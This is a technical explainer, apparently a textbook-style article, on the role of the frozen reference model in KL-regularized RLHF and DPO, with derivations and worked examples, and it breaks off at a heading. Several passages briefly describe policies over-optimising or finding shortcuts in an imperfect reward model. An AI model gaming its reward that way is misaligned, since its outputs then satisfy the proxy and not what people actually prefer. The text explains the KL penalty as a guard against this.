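# The reference policy as an implicit counterfactual in KL-regularized RLHF and DPO

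## What a reference model is and why training penalises leaving it

A reference model, or reference policy, is a frozen language model that developers use as a point of comparison while training a second model on human preferences. It is usually a copy of the second model, saved just before that training starts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the second model for responses that people would probably prefer, but reduces the reward when those responses have become more probable than they were under the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method without a separate reward model, uses the comparison with the reference model as the reward. Both methods compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text.

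### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has already written, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from them. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses that product to treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The action here is an entire response y to a prompt x, and π(y|x) is its probability.

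If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. Such products shrink fast, and a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give a probability below 10^−30. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 ≈ −4.61 (in natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat). Each added token can only lower the sum, so a long response nearly always has a lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is.

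The log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), compares the probabilities that a model π and the reference policy π_ref assign to the same response y, given a prompt x. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.69 when π assigns the response twice the probability that π_ref does, and about −0.69 when π assigns it half the probability.

### From web text to demonstrations

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question. To build InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). This step is supervised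 fine-tuning (SFT), and its loss is the negative log-probability of the example responses.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two limits of imitation. The loss does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms, and it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Still, the SFT model encodes fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. The SFT model is most often used as the reference.

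### From choices to rewards

The next step is to collect human judgments of the model's output. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original poster and various baselines, then had people choose the better of two. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Comparisons were easier to work with than ratings. Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their setup, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed.

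People also disagree about pairs. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to predict a probability, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a score r, the reward, and sets the probability that a person chooses response A over response B at

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

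When the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. A reward model is a network, usually a modified language model, that outputs these rewards. Developers train it by making the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so preference data can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

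### The penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, one could train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy with billions of parameters can, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) puts it, "very quickly find shortcuts" in it. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

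maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts from a dataset and over responses that the policy in training generates itself. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over those same responses:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the tuned policy and the reference policy agree, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β weights the divergence against the reward, so a larger β holds the tuned policy closer to the reference.

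A prompt with only two possible responses shows the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference. Suppose the reference gives a curt answer with probability 0.8 and a full one with probability 0.2, the reward model scores them 0 and 1, and training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The full answer is now three times as probable, a log-ratio of 1.10, and the curt one is half as probable, a log-ratio of −0.69. The KL divergence is 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × (−0.69) = 0.38 nats. The table compares this policy with one that stays at the reference and one that always gives the full answer.

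| Probability of the full answer | Expected reward | KL | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the reference) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.84 | 0.20 | −2.22 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty hardly matters and the policy that always gives the full answer comes out best. At β = 0.5 the halfway policy wins, and giving the full answer every time is no better than never having trained at all. At β = 2 the best of the three is the reference. (The exact optimum has a simple formula, which is where DPO begins.)

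The penalty averages over the tuned policy's own responses. This form is called reverse KL, and most practical implementations use it, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). Averaging this way makes the penalty lopsided. In the example, dropping the curt answer altogether leads to a penalty of at most 1.61 nats, but if the reference had given the full answer a probability of zero, any use of it would have made the penalty infinite.

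The penalty depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference, so a low reference probability isn't penalised by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the policy is penalised for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. That is a fair description of what usually happens, but going from 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same log-ratio as going from 0.0002 to 0.0006. A response that has become less probable has a negative log-ratio, so the penalty term slightly increases its reward. At β = 0.5, the curt answer above gains 0.35.

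Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. The tuned policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The frozen copy only computes log-probabilities for the same text, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the penalty does too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method of applying the penalty at each token and the reward model's score once, at the end of the response. An optimisation algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the penalty.

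### Where the penalty came from

The use of a frozen copy predates RLHF for language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks to generate melodies and drug-like molecules. A network trained only to predict the next note produced tunes that wandered, so they added rewards based on rules of music theory and kept a fixed copy of the original network to supply the note probabilities learned from data. The objective came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. They kept the tuned network close to the original so that it would retain what it had learned from real music and produce varied samples, and because hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted.

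Their derivation also shows that the penalty has two parts. Subtracting β times the log-ratio is the same as adding β log π_ref(y|x) and subtracting β log π(y|x). The first part favours text to which the reference assigns high probability. The second, known as an entropy bonus, favours spreading probability over many responses. When Jaques and colleagues wrote down a version with only the first part, the optimal policy was deterministic and always chose the single best note.

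Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to preference training with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and they ran the opposite test, with the second part alone. They trained a model to continue passages from novels with positive sentiment, as scored by an automatic classifier, once with no penalty and once with just an entropy bonus. Both models reached a score equivalent to 99.97% positive but wrote gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". These are only a few printed samples from one artificial task, but they suggest that variety is not the main thing the penalty supplies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that an entropy bonus has another weakness in text generation, because a policy can increase the bonus just by writing longer responses, whereas a reference model naturally counteracts this.

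Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the full penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task definition, because labellers judged style while the penalty was meant to encourage coherence and relevance. A coding error in the same project showed how separate the roles of reward and penalty are. It reversed the sign of the reward but preserved the pull toward natural language. The labellers' instructions treated sexually explicit text as very bad, so overnight the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which was still coherent.

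The penalty also allowed a fair amount of movement. For the sentiment task with human labellers, they adjusted β during training to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats. A typical 24-token continuation from the trained policy was then about 22,000 (e^10) times likelier under that policy than under the reference, or about 1.5 times likelier per token.

Stiennon and colleagues kept the formula and used as reference a model already fine-tuned to write summaries. They wrote that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one narrow way of responding, and keeps outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. They no longer listed coherence as a separate purpose. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason for their per-token penalty, which was to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model, that is, the pursuit of its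 score past the point where people agree with it. They also found that the penalised models did worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, and they mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning to repair most of the damage. The hope in *Sequence Tutor* that closeness to a frozen copy would preserve what the model had learned was therefore only partly met. Some of the loss may have occurred because the frozen copy was the SFT model and not GPT-3 itself.

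The formula has changed less than the explanations for it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) says the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood" and proposes interpreting the reference model as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that the reward then updates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, says the penalty protects against exploiting the reward model, preserves diversity, and makes the optimisation problem well-posed.

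The log-ratio means something different under each of these purposes. If the purpose is variety, a high log-ratio is a sign that the policy is concentrating on too few responses, and the probability the reference assigns to any one of them hardly matters. If the purpose is to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, the log-ratio roughly indicates how far to trust the reward model's score. This works to the extent that the reward model was trained on the reference's own samples, as it was in Ziegler and colleagues' simpler runs and for much of the InstructGPT data. If the purpose is fluent, relevant text, the reference provides a standard of quality that the labellers were not asked to apply.

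In every case, the computation measures how much more likely each output has become than it was under the untuned model.

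## How a log-probability ratio comes to act as a reward

Of the three policies compared above, the best at β = 0.5 gave the full answer 60% of the time, while the true best policy gives it about 65% of the time. That figure comes from an exact formula for the best policy, which holds for any reward and any β. DPO comes from solving this formula for the reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy determines the reward for which it is best, up to a constant for each prompt, so the language model can take the place of the reward model.

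### The best policy for a given reward

The objective is an average over prompts, so one can look for the best policy one prompt at a time. (This assumes that the policy can take any probabilities for one prompt whatever it does for the others, which matters later.) Expected reward and KL divergence are both averages over the tuned policy's responses, and they combine into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

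Now take −β outside the bracket and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The sum looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the inner denominator, which is the reference probability of a response multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. It isn't quite one, because these products don't add up to 1 over all responses. Their total is the partition function,

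Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which is also the reference's average of exp(r/β). Dividing each product by the total gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π* (Gibbs' inequality). So π* maximizes the objective, and the maximum value is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues cite several derivations of this result that predate DPO, including one in a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control.

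According to the formula, the best policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted. A response that the reference never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had against each other under the reference. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds against the other increase by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

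Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.2785 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.3785 | +0.23 |
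| C | 0.10 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.3430 | +1.23 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.154, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The expected reward rises from 0.50 under the reference to 1.06 under the optimal policy, whose KL divergence from the reference is 0.30, so the objective is about 0.77, which is log Z. A policy that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 2.30, so its objective would be −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the reference.

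### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

For answer C, this gives 1.23 + 0.77 = 2, which is the correct reward. The equation recovers the reward of any response from two log-probabilities and Z. But Z is a sum over every text the model could generate, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

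But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The β log Z(x) terms cancel in that difference, so the calculation doesn't require Z. For B against A, the log-ratios differ by 0.23 − (−0.77) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards, and the predicted chance that a person chooses B is σ(1), or 73%.

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the model in training. Write y_w for the response a person preferred and y_l for the one they rejected. The DPO loss for this pair is

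L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that β times the log-ratio, the implicit reward, stands where the reward model's output used to be. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book, says people often miss this and think of DPO as training a policy directly, when it is fitting a reward model whose best policy happens to be the network itself.

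Implementing the loss takes a few lines of code. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. The reference model's two log-probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once and store them. According to Lambert, this reduces peak memory use by 50%.

Z also cancels when people rank more than two responses, as the InstructGPT labellers did. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It fills the places from the top, choosing each response from those that remain with probability proportional to exp(reward). For the three answers, the ranking C, B, A has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49, using either the rewards or the log-ratios. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to train models that write code. A program ranks above another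 only if it passes all the tests the other passes and at least one more, and the loss sums the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with those comparisons. No person states a preference, but each program's score is still β times the log-ratio.

### What preferences leave undetermined

As explained earlier, preference data don't determine the absolute level of the reward, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on that level. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy. In the example, adding 10 to every reward multiplies both Z and every product in the table by about 22,000, so the optimal probabilities stay the same.

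Still, a policy has one particular log-ratio for each response, so the implicit reward must be one particular member of its class. Rafailov and colleagues identify it as the member for which

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

The average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is 1. Since r is defined as β times the log-ratio, each term in the sum is π(y|x), and these probabilities add up to 1. For the three answers, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and the terms are 0.2785, 0.3785 and 0.3430. Adding any nonzero constant to the rewards would change the total, so only one member of each class has an average of 1. The proof requires the reference to give every response a probability above zero.

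DPO therefore needs no separate convention for the level of the reward, unlike the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues. Its implicit reward is the original reward minus β log Z(x), the soft value, which serves as a baseline for the prompt. This baseline differs from prompt to prompt, and DPO doesn't compute it. An implicit reward of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.5 on another thus doesn't show that the first response has the higher original reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) likewise notes that the model can represent the true reward only up to a shift for each prompt.

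The equation for the reward also holds for a policy that has not finished training. If the reward is β times any policy's log-ratio to the reference, the formula for the optimum returns that same policy. Yamashita and colleagues use this correspondence to justify their scores. Even halfway through training, a DPO model is already optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL-regularized objective. That reward may poorly reflect what people want, and training changes it until it fits their choices.

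The pairs can leave more than a constant undetermined. Suppose people compare A and B many times but never see C. Their choices determine that B should be 1.36 times as probable as A, because a reward difference of 1 implies that ratio, but not how much probability is left for C. The optimal policy in the table has this ratio, but so does a policy that gives A 0.042, B 0.058 and C 0.90, which makes both A and B much rarer than they were under the reference. The two policies have the same loss. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore require a chain of comparisons linking every response to every other for each prompt before they go from pairs to a whole policy. They expect ordinary datasets to satisfy this condition. That may be true for the responses in the dataset, but each dialogue in the Anthropic data that Rafailov and colleagues used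 has only two responses, and the comparison between them doesn't link them to the other texts a model could write.

The probability of a preferred response can fall during training, as long as the rejected one's falls faster. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert shows this with a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. The gap between the implicit rewards widened, while the preferred responses' log-probability could still drift down.

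### The margin equation

Much of DPO's behaviour is easier to see in terms of margins. The policy margin of a pair is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the tuned policy, and the reference margin is the same difference under the reference. A positive margin means that the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Taking the formula for π* for both responses and subtracting the logarithms, so that Z disappears again, gives

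optimal policy margin = reference margin + (reward difference) / β.

Yang and colleagues state the equation in this form. For the three answers at β = 1, it gives the following.

| Pair (better answer first) | Reference margin | Reward difference / β | Optimal policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.69 | 1 | +0.31 |
| C over A | −1.79 | 2 | +0.21 |
| C over B | −1.10 | 1 | −0.10 |

The reference ranks all three pairs in the wrong order. The optimal policy corrects two of them, but B stays slightly more probable than C, even though C has the higher reward, because B's log-probability advantage under the reference is larger than C's reward advantage. The negative margin of C over B is therefore optimal for this reward and this β. Halving β to 0.5 doubles the reward term and raises the margin to +0.90.

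The DPO loss has an equally short form in these terms:

L = −log σ( β · (policy margin − reference margin) ).

The predicted preference depends on how far the policy's margin has moved from the reference's, not on the margin's sign. A policy margin of −0.10 for C over B corresponds to a 73% predicted preference for C, because the margin has risen by 1 from the reference.

### What one training step does

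Write u for the expression inside σ, that is, β times the change in the margin. The slope of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference is frozen, so its log-probabilities add nothing when one differentiates u, and the gradient for a pair is

∇L = −β · σ(−u) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

Each gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, scaled by the weight σ(−u). This weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the person would prefer the rejected response, so pairs that the implicit reward predicts badly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

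The reference appears only in the weight, so it affects how strongly a pair still pushes the policy after the margin has moved, but not the direction of the push.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes that when training starts from the reference itself, every log-ratio is zero and so is every implicit reward. The weight is then σ(0) = 1/2 for every pair, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A pair that the reference ranks correctly by a wide margin starts with the same weight as one it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin.

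β then controls how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. At β = 1, the weight falls to 0.27 once the margin has grown by 1, and to 0.05 once it has grown by 3. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default (0.5 for summaries). At 0.1, the margin has to grow by 10 before the weight falls to 0.27. That growth changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000, which is again a small shift per token in a long response.

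Where the movement stops depends on the labels. If 73% of people prefer C to B, the dataset contains the pair in both orders, and the two versions push in opposite directions. At β = 1, the pushes are 0.73 × σ(−u) and 0.27 × σ(u), which balance at u = 1. The margin has then grown by exactly the reward difference, as the margin equation requires. If every label for the pair goes the same way, there is no opposing push to balance the first. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* proves that the best-fitting difference between the implicit rewards is then infinite, whatever the value of β.

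The proof in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) covers perfectly consistent labels, but a pair that appears only once in a dataset has the same effect on the loss. In practice, the movement is limited because developers stop training and because the same parameters have to fit many pairs.

### The same optimum by different routes

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under ideal conditions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods reach the best achievable value of the penalised objective, given unlimited preference data, perfect optimisation, a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy that can represent π*. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that both methods fit the same reward to the pooled choices even when people's preferences differ, and that they produce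 the same policy if DPO's β equals the penalty coefficient in RLHF.

Yang and colleagues dispute the equivalence for pairs like C and B, where the optimum leaves the better answer less probable. Their argument appears to require that the labels for a pair always favor the same answer. With labels split 73 to 27, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of −0.10, which is also the margin at the RLHF optimum.

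Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO and PPO optimize their shared objective on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. Since both methods have the same optimum, the gap suggests that PPO was not reaching it. The experiment used one small model, an easy task and the PPO implementations of 2023.

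The ideal conditions assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, all equally likely at first, and a policy with a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more probable and the second less, with the odds of the third in between. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises the parameter to fit them. This makes the second response, which is the best, less probable, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. RLHF would have lowered the parameter, because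 its objective averages over all three responses. The example is tiny and built to fail, but it assumes unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so cleaner data would not have helped.

DPO can also have the advantage. Shi and colleagues find that when the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't pass the preferences through a weaker network first. They mention InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion. With limited data, a separate reward model can again do better. In a task they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, while the error of a reward model restricted to a few features can fall to about k · log(d)/n.

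The other large difference is which responses each method evaluates. RLHF applies the penalty to samples from the current policy, so if the policy drifts toward odd text, that text appears in the samples and its log-ratio lowers its reward. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe is to sample these from the reference, but they expected people to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from other models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly integrated into the loss through the reference. That is accurate for the optimum, but the loss contains no KL term and does not measure the log-ratio of any response outside the pairs.

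DPO may have a lower ceiling than reinforcement learning. Lambert says the most commonly proposed reason, apart from the falling probability of preferred responses, is that DPO trains on text that earlier or different models wrote. Online variants of DPO address this by sampling new pairs from the current policy and labelling them during training. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases where the policy can't represent the optimum, online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF, even with a specially designed sampler.

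## The implicit reward as an advantage over the reference model's own answers

In DPO's equation, the reward is the sum of the implicit reward and β log Z(x). Solving it for the implicit reward gives

β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x), with V(x) = β · log E_ref[ exp(r(x, y)/β) ].

E_ref is the average over the reference's possible answers to the prompt, and V(x) is the soft value. So at the optimum, the implicit reward of a response is its reward minus a summary of the rewards the reference's answers to the same prompt would receive. In reinforcement learning, an advantage is a reward measured against a baseline of this kind. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, call this difference the optimal advantage.

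The soft value is higher than the reference's average reward, unless all the reference's answers get the same reward. It is also the maximum of the penalised objective, that is, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. For the three answers A, B and C at β = 1, the soft value is 0.77, while the reference's average reward is 0.50.

### Between the average and the best

How far the soft value lies above the average depends on β. When β is much larger than the rewards, r/β is small, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging this over the reference's answers, and using log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2, gives

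V(x) ≈ E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r) / (2β).

The baseline therefore approaches the reference's mean reward as β grows, with a correction for the variance of the rewards. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.45, so the formula gives 0.5225 at β = 10, where the exact value is 0.523. At β = 1 it gives 0.725, which is 0.04 too low. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same effect for training losses, where exponentiating before averaging adds a term proportional to the variance.

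When β is small, the highest reward dominates the average of exp(r/β). If r_max is that reward and p is the total probability that the reference gives to answers earning it, then

V(x) ≈ r_max + β · log p.

Since log p is negative, this is the best reward minus a penalty that grows as the answer gets rarer. At β = 0.1, the penalty for answer C is 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, so the baseline is 1.77.

| β | Soft value | Implicit reward of A | of B | of C |
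|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (limit) | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | −0.52 | +0.48 | +1.48 |
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.77 | +0.23 | +1.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | −1.77 | −0.77 | +0.23 |
| near zero (limit) | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the soft value as running between the average and the maximum in this way. The maximum is taken only over answers the reference can produce. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states this restriction for single tokens. If the reference never gave answer C, the last baseline in the table would be 1 and B's implicit reward would be 0.

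B's implicit reward is positive when β is above about 0.56 and negative when β is below it. Below that value, B is less probable than under the reference, even though its reward is twice the reference's average, because the weaker KL penalty shifts probability from B to C, which has a higher reward.

There is also an exact formula for the gap between the soft value and the mean. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives it for training setups in which the reference is an earlier checkpoint that generated the data, but the algebra holds for any reference:

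V(x) = E_ref[r] + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π* ).

At β = 1 this is 0.50 + 0.27, so the reference's own answers have an average implicit reward of −0.27. Someone who samples answers from the untuned model and scores them with the log-ratio should therefore expect a negative average, even if the untuned model was good.

### The same answer beside better alternatives

If we keep the three rewards and β = 1 but swap the reference's probabilities for A and C, the reference usually gives the best answer.

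| Answer | Reward | First reference | Implicit reward | Optimal probability | Swapped reference | Implicit reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | −0.77 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −1.68 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | +0.23 | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.68 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | +1.23 | 0.34 | 0.60 | +0.32 | 0.83 |

The soft value rises from 0.77 to 1.68, and B's implicit reward falls from +0.23 to −0.68. B still has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.30 under both references, so its implicit reward falls only because the reference's other answers have improved. The differences between implicit rewards stay the same (B is 1 above A and 1 below C in both cases), so the predicted preferences don't change.

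A positive implicit reward thus means that the response's reward exceeds the soft value for this prompt, β and reference. The sign alone doesn't determine whether the response is good or bad. Comparing the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt is still valid, because the soft value cancels.

The size of the implicit reward depends as much on how difficult the problem is for the reference as on the answer. Suppose a correct answer to a maths problem has a reward of 1, a wrong answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. If the reference solves the problem one time in eight, the soft value is 0.29, so a correct answer has an implicit reward of +0.71 and a wrong answer has −0.29. If it solves the problem seven times in eight, the soft value is 0.94, so a correct answer has an implicit reward of only +0.06 and a wrong answer has −0.94.

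### How policy-gradient baselines differ

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, also subtract a baseline from the reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the policy samples a response, and the update is

(r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The gradient is the direction that makes the response more probable, as Lambert explains, and the number multiplying it sets the size and sign of the update. The baseline b(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero. Multiplying that average by b(x) still gives zero, so the baseline doesn't change the average update.

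A baseline reduces noise. If three answers have rewards of 100, 101 and 102, then without a baseline every sampled answer gets a large push upward, and the small differences only show after averaging many samples. With a baseline of 101, the pushes are −1, 0 and +1. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classical result that a baseline reduces variance without adding bias.

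PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for training models to reason, instead samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The mean includes the response itself, which makes the average update slightly smaller, though this effect vanishes in large groups. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), acts like multiplying β by the standard deviation, so the KL penalty weakens as the policy settles on one kind of answer.

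*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that subtracting a constant baseline from every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the normalisation cancels it. Swapping the reference, however, raises C's optimal probability from 0.34 to 0.83. It does so by changing the reference probabilities that the exponentiated rewards multiply, not by changing the soft value.

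The baselines also differ in whose answers they average. GRPO uses the current policy's answers, so its baseline rises as the policy improves, while the soft value uses the reference's answers and stays fixed as long as the reference does. At the optimum for the first reference, the policy's mean reward is 1.06. B's reward of 1 is therefore 0.06 below GRPO's baseline, but it is 0.23 above the soft value, which gives B an implicit reward of +0.23. Once the KL penalty is included, all three answers equal the soft value, since reward minus β times the log-ratio is 0 + 0.77 for A, 1 − 0.23 for B and 2 − 1.23 for C. No answer is then above or below average, so the policy gradient is zero.

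Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the fixed baseline in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. They sampled eight answers per problem from the reference to estimate V(x), then trained the policy by least squares to make β times its log-ratio match r − V(x). With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition maths, their method took 11 hours and scored 76.2% on a standard test, while GRPO took 20 hours and scored 73.2%. Its KL divergence from the reference was less than half of GRPO's. On the two smaller models, the two methods were about equally accurate.

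A small β makes the soft value hard to estimate. Ritter and colleagues point out that as β approaches zero, the estimate becomes the best reward in the sample, and eight samples from the first reference above would miss answer C 43% of the time. Brantley and colleagues trained with β = 0.001 but used β = 0.5 for the baseline to get smoother estimates. If the reference solves a problem one time in eight, the true soft value at β = 0.001 is 0.998, while their formula with β = 0.5 gives 0.29. Their baseline therefore lies between the average reward and the optimal baseline. Their results are evidence that a fixed baseline from the reference is practical, but they don't test the exact identity.

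### One token at a time

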